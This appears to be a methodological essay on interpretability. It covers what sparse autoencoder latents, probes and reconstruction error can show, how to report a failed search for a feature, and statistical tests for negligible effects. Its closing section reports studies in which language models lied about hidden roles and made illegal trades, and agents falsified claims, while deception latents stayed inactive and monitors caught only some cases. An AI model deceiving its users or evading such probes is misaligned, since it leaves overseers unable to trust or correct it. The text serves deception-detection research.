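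A more tolerant view is that the right unit depends on the explanation someone wants. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats accounts based on neurons, sparse latents, circuits and populations as compatible descriptions at different scales. Davies and Khakzar draw a related distinction between what a network represents and what operations it performs. They take it from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated a system's goal, its representations and algorithms, and its physical implementation.

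The best argument for this view is an analogy with software testing. A tester may divide a program's inputs into groups that the program should handle in the same way, then check one case from each. The groups don't have to match any variable in the code to help find bugs. Similarly, a latent for each combination of colour and shape can help predict a network's behaviour even if the network processes colour and shape separately.

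The danger is that every choice of unit becomes acceptable. Two accounts can agree on every input researchers have tried but disagree about new ones, in which case at most one is right. Someone who thinks in terms of blue squares and red circles may have no prediction for the first blue circle, while someone who thinks in terms of colour and shape does. Under L6, people may therefore describe a network in whatever units suit them, but if they claim that the network computes with those units, a description in those units has to predict the results of interventions that nobody has yet tried.

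Most representation-level claims hold whatever the basic unit is, so they can be made without settling this dispute. The choice of unit matters when someone wants to name a part, edit it or explain the computation.

### Is a representation-level claim a retreat?

A sceptic may see the choice of level as an excuse. A researcher who looks for a latent that tracks deception and finds none can still claim that the model represents deception "in a distributed way". This claim is weaker than the original one, and it seems that no result could have counted against it. The objection is stronger still because probes succeed so easily on random networks that, against a low baseline, the weaker claim will nearly always be true.

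The charge is fair when the researcher picks the level after seeing the results. Suppose someone tests for a single latent with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and, if that finds nothing, tests a probe with the same risk. If the network doesn't encode the concept, the chance that one of the two tests gives a false positive is up to 10 per cent.

The researcher can remove the extra risk by deciding in advance to test the representation-level claim first, and to test the feature-level claim only if the first one passes. If the network encodes nothing, the researcher then announces a false result only when the probe passes by luck, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. This order is also logical, because a feature-level claim implies a representation-level one when the class of decoders is wide enough.

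Stating the level in advance also means that the representation-level claim has its own evidence. The researcher has already chosen a decoder class, a baseline and a score that would refute the claim, and none of these changes if the search for a latent fails. If the plan needed only a detector, the researcher has no stronger claim to withdraw. A researcher who changes level afterwards can still say so and test the new claim on fresh data.

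Smith and colleagues' work on harmful intent comes close to this. They used the linear probe as the baseline that the latents had to beat, so its success was not a fallback claim they came up with after the latents did badly.

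## Reporting that no single feature was found

A search for a single latent can fail because the information is missing or because it is spread over many latents. Gupte and colleagues separated these two cases in their study of models trained on their own output. At each of five generations, they trained probes on 35 yes-or-no tasks about things such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task. They measured the harm from self-training as

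damage = accuracy with the copy trained on real text − accuracy with the model trained on its own output

The comparison with the copy matters because any further training changes a model. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 23.2 to about 30 even in the Pythia-160M copy. By the fifth generation, perplexity was 2.13 times as high in the self-trained Pythia as in its copy, and 1.46 times as high in the self-trained Gemma-2-2B as in its copy.

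In Pythia, probes on a few latents got steadily worse, but probes on all the latents hardly did. The information had therefore dispersed among the latents, as it does when someone rotates the sixty-four variables. If it had disappeared from them, probes on all the latents would have got worse too.

A stable score on all the latents shows only that enough information remains for the task, because a redundant copy of a quantity could disappear without lowering the score.

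In Gemma, reconstruction with the original dictionary got much worse at layer 19, but probes on a few latents showed no consistent trend there. The clearest damage to those probes was at layer 12, and adapting the dictionary removed most of it. Layer 5 hardly changed. Interventions on latents gave less uniform results in both models. One test removed latents linked to a misleading cue, such as gender, to see whether a probe for profession improved. This usually worked less well after self-training. Another test measured whether ablating the latents for one class harmed only that class's probe, and self-training did not consistently worsen the result. Because the effect depends on the measure, a report that latents have become "less useful" should specify which one it used.

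### Four probes for one quantity

To see what a dictionary leaves out, a researcher needs to probe the raw activations and the dictionary's reconstruction of them, as well as the latents. In the table, "high" means a newly trained linear probe reaches a preset score on fresh examples.

| Raw activation | Reconstruction | All latents | Best latent | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
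| High | High | High | High | One latent tracks the quantity |
| High | High | High | Low | The dictionary keeps the information but spreads it over several latents |
| High | Low | High | Low | The latents respond to the quantity, but adding up their directions doesn't restore it |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The dictionary misses the information, which remains in the reconstruction error |
| Low | Low | High | High or low | The activation encodes the quantity in a form that a linear probe can't read directly |
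| Low | Low | Low | Low | These probes give no evidence that the activation encodes the quantity |

Some patterns are missing because they should not occur. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions, so for any probe weights w,

w·ĥ = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b

A linear probe on all the latents can therefore reproduce any linear probe on the reconstruction. If the probe on the latents scores lower, the likely cause is overfitting, since a dictionary may have far more latents than the researcher has examples.

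Shi and colleagues' neuron, which stores two rare quantities as h = A − B, produces the result in the fifth row. A dictionary with the latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) reconstructs the neuron exactly, and its first latent tracks A almost perfectly, although a linear probe on the neuron does much worse. A low score on raw activations therefore refutes only a claim about linear probes. For the same reason, the result in the last row doesn't show whether a nonlinear decoder would succeed.

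Which row applies can also depend on the test data. In the harmful-intent experiment, the reconstruction did almost as well as the raw activation on familiar requests but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar requests would have chosen the second row and might have missed the loss of information described in the fourth.

### Information in the reconstruction error

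The reconstruction error is e = h − ĥ, so a probe's reading splits into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

If a quantity is decodable from h but not from ĥ, the probe on h must be relying on e. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what e contains. They recorded about 247,000 activations per model from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, passed them through existing dictionaries, and fitted a linear map to predict each activation's error from the activation itself. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary.

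If a dictionary rebuilt every direction perfectly except for ten that it ignored, its error would be exactly the activation's component along those ten, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. The high figures therefore suggest that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. The reconstructions were also about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but this alone does not explain the figures. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1, whereas the actual similarity was about 0.5.

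By contrast, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided that about the same number of latents were active. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to describe. A larger dictionary might therefore have a latent for a quantity in the predictable part, but there is less reason to expect one for a quantity in the unpredictable part.

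A probe trained on the error e can recover information that is also in the reconstruction ĥ. Suppose that q lies along the direction v and the dictionary restores 90 per cent of it, so that ĥ = 0.9qv and e = 0.1qv. Without noise, a linear probe recovers q perfectly from either. Success on the error therefore doesn't show that the dictionary missed q unless a probe on the reconstruction fails.

If that probe fails, the cause may be the dictionary's directions or an encoder that doesn't activate the right latents. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguished these two causes by keeping the learned directions and replacing only the encoder with a slower search. In the dark-matter study, a similar replacement reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent, so the encoder was a minor part of the problem there. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the training text may contain too few examples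 of a rare concept, a problem that neither a better encoder nor a better search would fix.

### What a negative report should state

Someone who reads that "no latent tracks X" needs to know how hard the researcher looked and what the search could have found. That takes at least the following:

- the quantity, the source of the labels and an estimate of how often they are wrong
- the model, layer and token position
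- every dictionary searched, with its width, sparsity, training text and seed
- the rule for choosing the best latent, and the score that would have counted as success
- the score of a probe on the whole activation, which serves as a ceiling, and a suitable baseline
- the result of the same search for a positive control, a quantity known to have a single latent
- the scores of top-k probes for several values of k
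- an interval for the best latent's score, not just the score itself
- any causal test and its control, or a statement that there was none

Label errors can keep even a perfect latent from reaching a required F1 score. Suppose that 5 per cent of examples have the property, that a latent is active on exactly those examples, and that 2 per cent of all labels are wrong at random. The errors change the labels of 0.1 per cent of examples from positive to negative and 1.9 per cent from negative to positive. As a result, 6.8 per cent of examples have a positive label, and 4.9 per cent both have a positive label and activate the latent. The latent's F1 score is 2 × 4.9/(5 + 6.8), or 0.83, so a researcher who required 0.9 would reject it.

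The list of dictionaries matters because a dictionary's width and seed can determine whether a quantity has its own latent. A search of one dictionary supports a claim only about that dictionary. If the model was trained further after the dictionary was built, as in Gupte and colleagues' frozen condition, the report should say so, because the search may have failed because the dictionary was outdated.

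The top-k scores help show how the dictionary represents the quantity. A large jump from k = 1 to k = 2 followed by a flat line suggests that the dictionary split the quantity between two latents, as it did with capital and lowercase "L". Fine tiling or a combination of many concepts should produce a slow rise over dozens of latents. The curve can't distinguish those two cases, but looking at when each latent is active often can.

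### Positive controls

A permutation test guards against reporting a latent that matched by luck, but not against missing a real one. To guard against that, the researcher can run a positive control, which is the same search, with the same number of examples and the same standard, for a quantity known to have a latent. If the search misses the control, its failure to find the target is weak evidence that the target has no latent.

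Good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has recovered the features being searched for. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' simulations, in which all 3,200 known directions were equally common, one kind of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. Judging by the reconstruction, a researcher would have expected most searches for these directions to succeed, but nearly all would have failed.

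The control has to be about as hard to find as the target. The latent for the phrase "living room" would be a poor control for a search for sarcasm, because sarcasm isn't tied to particular words. The control should also be about as rare as the target. Dictionaries often lack latents for rare quantities, so finding a common control is little evidence that the search could find a rare target. Several controls of varying rarity and abstractness are better than one, since they show roughly where the search stops working.

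### Supervised dictionaries as a ceiling

A linear probe on the raw activation shows how well a researcher can read a quantity, but not how well they could edit it using a few directions. To provide a baseline for editing, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built dictionaries from labels in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

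For each value x of an attribute, they computed a vector

u(x) = E[h | attribute = x] − E[h]

which is the average activation on sentences with that value, minus the overall average. A sentence's reconstruction is the overall average plus its three vectors. Nothing here requires a search, because the labels determine which vectors are active.

To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the relevant activations with these reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction, leaving the overall average and the reconstruction error, and checked whether the preference fell as far as it did when only the average was left. They ran the same tests on sparse autoencoders. The newer kinds were competitive with the supervised dictionaries, and some trained only on sentences of this type allowed edits that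 were about as effective.

Suppose that editing with supervised vectors changes a model's answer 90 per cent of the time, and editing with the best latents changes it 30 per cent of the time. The directions needed for the edit exist at that location, so the lower rate is due to the sparse autoencoder. If the supervised vectors change the answer only 35 per cent of the time, the latents work almost as well as directions built from labels. The problem may be the choice of attributes or the assumption that their vectors combine by addition.

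This ceiling is not a strict maximum. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes was crucial, and the other choices they tested did no better. Each attribute value also has a fixed vector, which suits names but not quantities that vary in degree. Somebody has to work out the relevant attributes for every new task, although the researchers show that it is possible to test just a few attributes at a few locations.

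### Small effects and equivalence tests

Suppose the best latent has an AUC of 0.60 on a small test set, with a standard error of 0.08. This is 1.25 standard errors above chance (0.50), so the p-value is about 0.21. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.47 to 0.73, so the data are compatible with both a useless latent and a fairly good one. If a report says that the latent "did not differ significantly from chance", the reason may simply be that the study was too small, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes about a similar p-value.

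*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) and other studies use the minimum detectable effect to judge which effects are too small for a test to detect reliably. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* computes it as 2.8 standard errors, the size of effect that a test at the 5 per cent level would detect 80 per cent of the time. In the example, this is 0.22, so the latent would have needed a true AUC of about 0.72 before the test was likely to detect it.

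To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher first has to choose the smallest effect that would matter, Δ, and justify it on practical grounds before seeing the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. It uses two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the effect is at least Δ and one against the hypothesis that it is at most −Δ, and both tests have to reject their hypotheses. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

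Suppose Δ is 0.05 in AUC, so the range is 0.45 to 0.55. With many more examples, a latent might have an AUC of 0.52 and a standard error of 0.01. This differs significantly from chance, with a p-value just under 0.05, but the interval of 0.504 to 0.536 lies inside the range, so the effect is negligible by the chosen standard. The small study's result did not differ significantly from chance, and its interval did not show that the effect was negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, used equivalence tests because, with more than 11,000 pairs of trials, even a trivial effect would have differed significantly from chance.

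That study reported the smallest margin at which both tests would reject, rather than fixing Δ. For the latent above, that margin is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.01, or about 0.036. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* rightly treats margins computed from the data as limits on effect size, not as proof that the effect is negligible. One of its margins was 0.427 standard deviations, and it called that result inconclusive. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) also warns that the usual procedure doesn't carry over directly when the margin is in standardised units, as it is for R².

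The sample size has to count independent examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports what it calls a "bounded absence", a limit of 0.4 standard deviations on an effect it did not find, with a minimum detectable effect of 0.335. But the 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts, a problem the paper itself points out. If additional measurements from the same prompt added no information, the minimum detectable effect would be √(195/75) times as large, or about 0.54, which is too large to support the 0.4 limit.

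A feature-level claim usually requires a latent to reach a threshold above chance, so denying the claim takes only a one-sided test. To report that no latent reaches an AUC of 0.85, the researcher has to show that the upper end of every latent's 90 per cent interval is below 0.85. Testing only the latent that scored highest in an earlier sample isn't enough, because a better one may have scored lower in that sample by chance.

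Checking thousands of latents in this way needs no correction for the number of tests, unlike a search for a match. If one latent really does reach 0.85, the researcher can wrongly report that none does only if that latent's own test is wrong, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time, however many others are tested. However, a large dictionary will contain some latents that score high by chance, and their intervals may extend above 0.85 and leave the result inconclusive.

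### A model report

The following report shows how these parts fit together. The experiment and all its numbers are invented.

> We looked for a latent that tracks whether a request asks for medical advice. Two people labelled 6,000 requests, half of them medical, and agreed on 97 per cent. A third person decided the rest. We recorded the model's activations at layer 20, at the last token of each request. We searched six dictionaries, three seeds at each of two widths (16,384 and 65,536), all trained on the same web text with about 60 active latents. Before the search, we set the standard for tracking at an AUC of 0.85. We ranked latents and trained probes on 2,000 requests, then scored them on 4,000 requests from other sources. As a positive control, we ran the same search for requests about cooking, which earlier work had linked to a single latent. The table gives results for the dictionary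 with the best single latent. We computed the intervals by resampling whole sources. No latent in any dictionary met the standard, and no latent's 90 per cent interval extended above 0.79. We did not intervene on the model, so we make no claim about what it uses.

| Invented results: what the probe reads | AUC | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the request only | 0.88 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
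| Raw activation | 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| All latents | 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Top 100 latents | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Top 20 latents | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Top 5 latents | 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Best latent | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Best latent for cooking (positive control) | 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.97 |

The report supports this sentence: "A linear probe can decode requests for medical advice from layer 20, but no single latent in these six dictionaries tracks them with an AUC of 0.85 or more."

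Failing to find a single feature doesn't support the claim that "the model represents requests for medical advice in a distributed way." The top-k scores show how the dictionaries divide the information. The model might still store this information along one direction, which the dictionaries split into latents for symptoms, drugs, doctors and so on. The researchers also didn't test neurons or other layers.

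A critic could still question the control. If cooking is much more common than medicine in the dictionaries' training text, finding a latent for cooking doesn't show that the search would have found one for medical advice. The report includes enough detail for the critic to make that objection and to repeat the search with a rarer topic as the control.

### "No deception latent was found"

The wording matters more when researchers are looking for deception, because people may take a failed search as a sign that a model is safe. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Secret Agenda* that models lied while most of the latents labelled "deception" stayed inactive. They adapted a party game in which one player has a hidden role and does best by lying about it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, though some played only a few games.

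The researchers then looked at latents whose automatically generated descriptions mentioned deception. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, latents described as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples of lying, while a latent for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, and the model still lied about its role, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

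DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the latents' descriptions may be inaccurate or that lying may depend on many latents together. They don't conclude that the models lied without representing deception, which is what the results would suggest if inactive deception latents showed that a model doesn't represent it. They also call their findings preliminary.

Their search leaves both explanations open. It started from the latents' descriptions, which can be misleading, as the one for the latent that identified places in Italy was. It would therefore have missed a latent that tracked lying but was described as something else. They trained no probe on whole activations from the game, so nobody knows which row of the table of outcomes applies. The banana latent is an informal positive control for steering, but an easy one, because bananas are a topic with their own vocabulary.

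In another task, they recorded a Llama model's latents on 149 prompts about insider trading. Plots of all the latents seemed to separate prompts on which the model made the illegal trade from those on which it refused. This suggests that a dictionary's latents can together contain information that the labelled ones miss, but the evidence is weak. The task was different, the researchers did not report accuracy on new prompts, and the latents that differed most concerned securities regulation, trading and quantities in data. The plots may therefore have separated kinds of prompt rather than deception from honesty.

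Other studies provide better representation-level evidence. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes for lying on Gemma-2-27B's raw activations with probes on all the latents at one layer. The probes on latents usually did about as well or slightly worse. This comparison does not show whether any one latent tracks lying. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8 per cent of cases at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed Gemini's transcripts. The result shows that GLM encodes signs of falsification in the text, but it does not show that Gemini represented its own deception while writing.

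Failing to find a deception latent shows that a model does not represent deception only if a model that did would have a single latent for it in the dictionaries searched, and the search would have found it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions the idea behind the first condition, that a state such as intending to deceive corresponds to a simple variable inside the model, as refusal seems to. Much work on sparse autoencoders seems to assume this, and it may be false.

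How much a failed search should change someone's mind depends on how often it would succeed if the model did represent deception. Suppose that a researcher starts out 80 per cent confident that it does, and that the search never gives a false positive. If the search would succeed 30 per cent of the time, its failure should lower that confidence to

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.74

If the search would find an existing deception latent 95 per cent of the time, its failure should lower confidence that one exists to about 17 per cent. The strength of "no deception latent was found" as evidence of absence therefore depends on the search's success rate. Positive controls are the main way to estimate that rate.

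Good controls for deception are hard to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. This shortage also weakens the evidence from any failed probe on whole activations, because bad labels may have caused the failure. To claim that a model doesn't represent deception, a researcher would need trustworthy labels, both linear and nonlinear decoders, tests at many layers, and confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out any effect that matters. Even then, the claim would cover only the decoders and situations tested.
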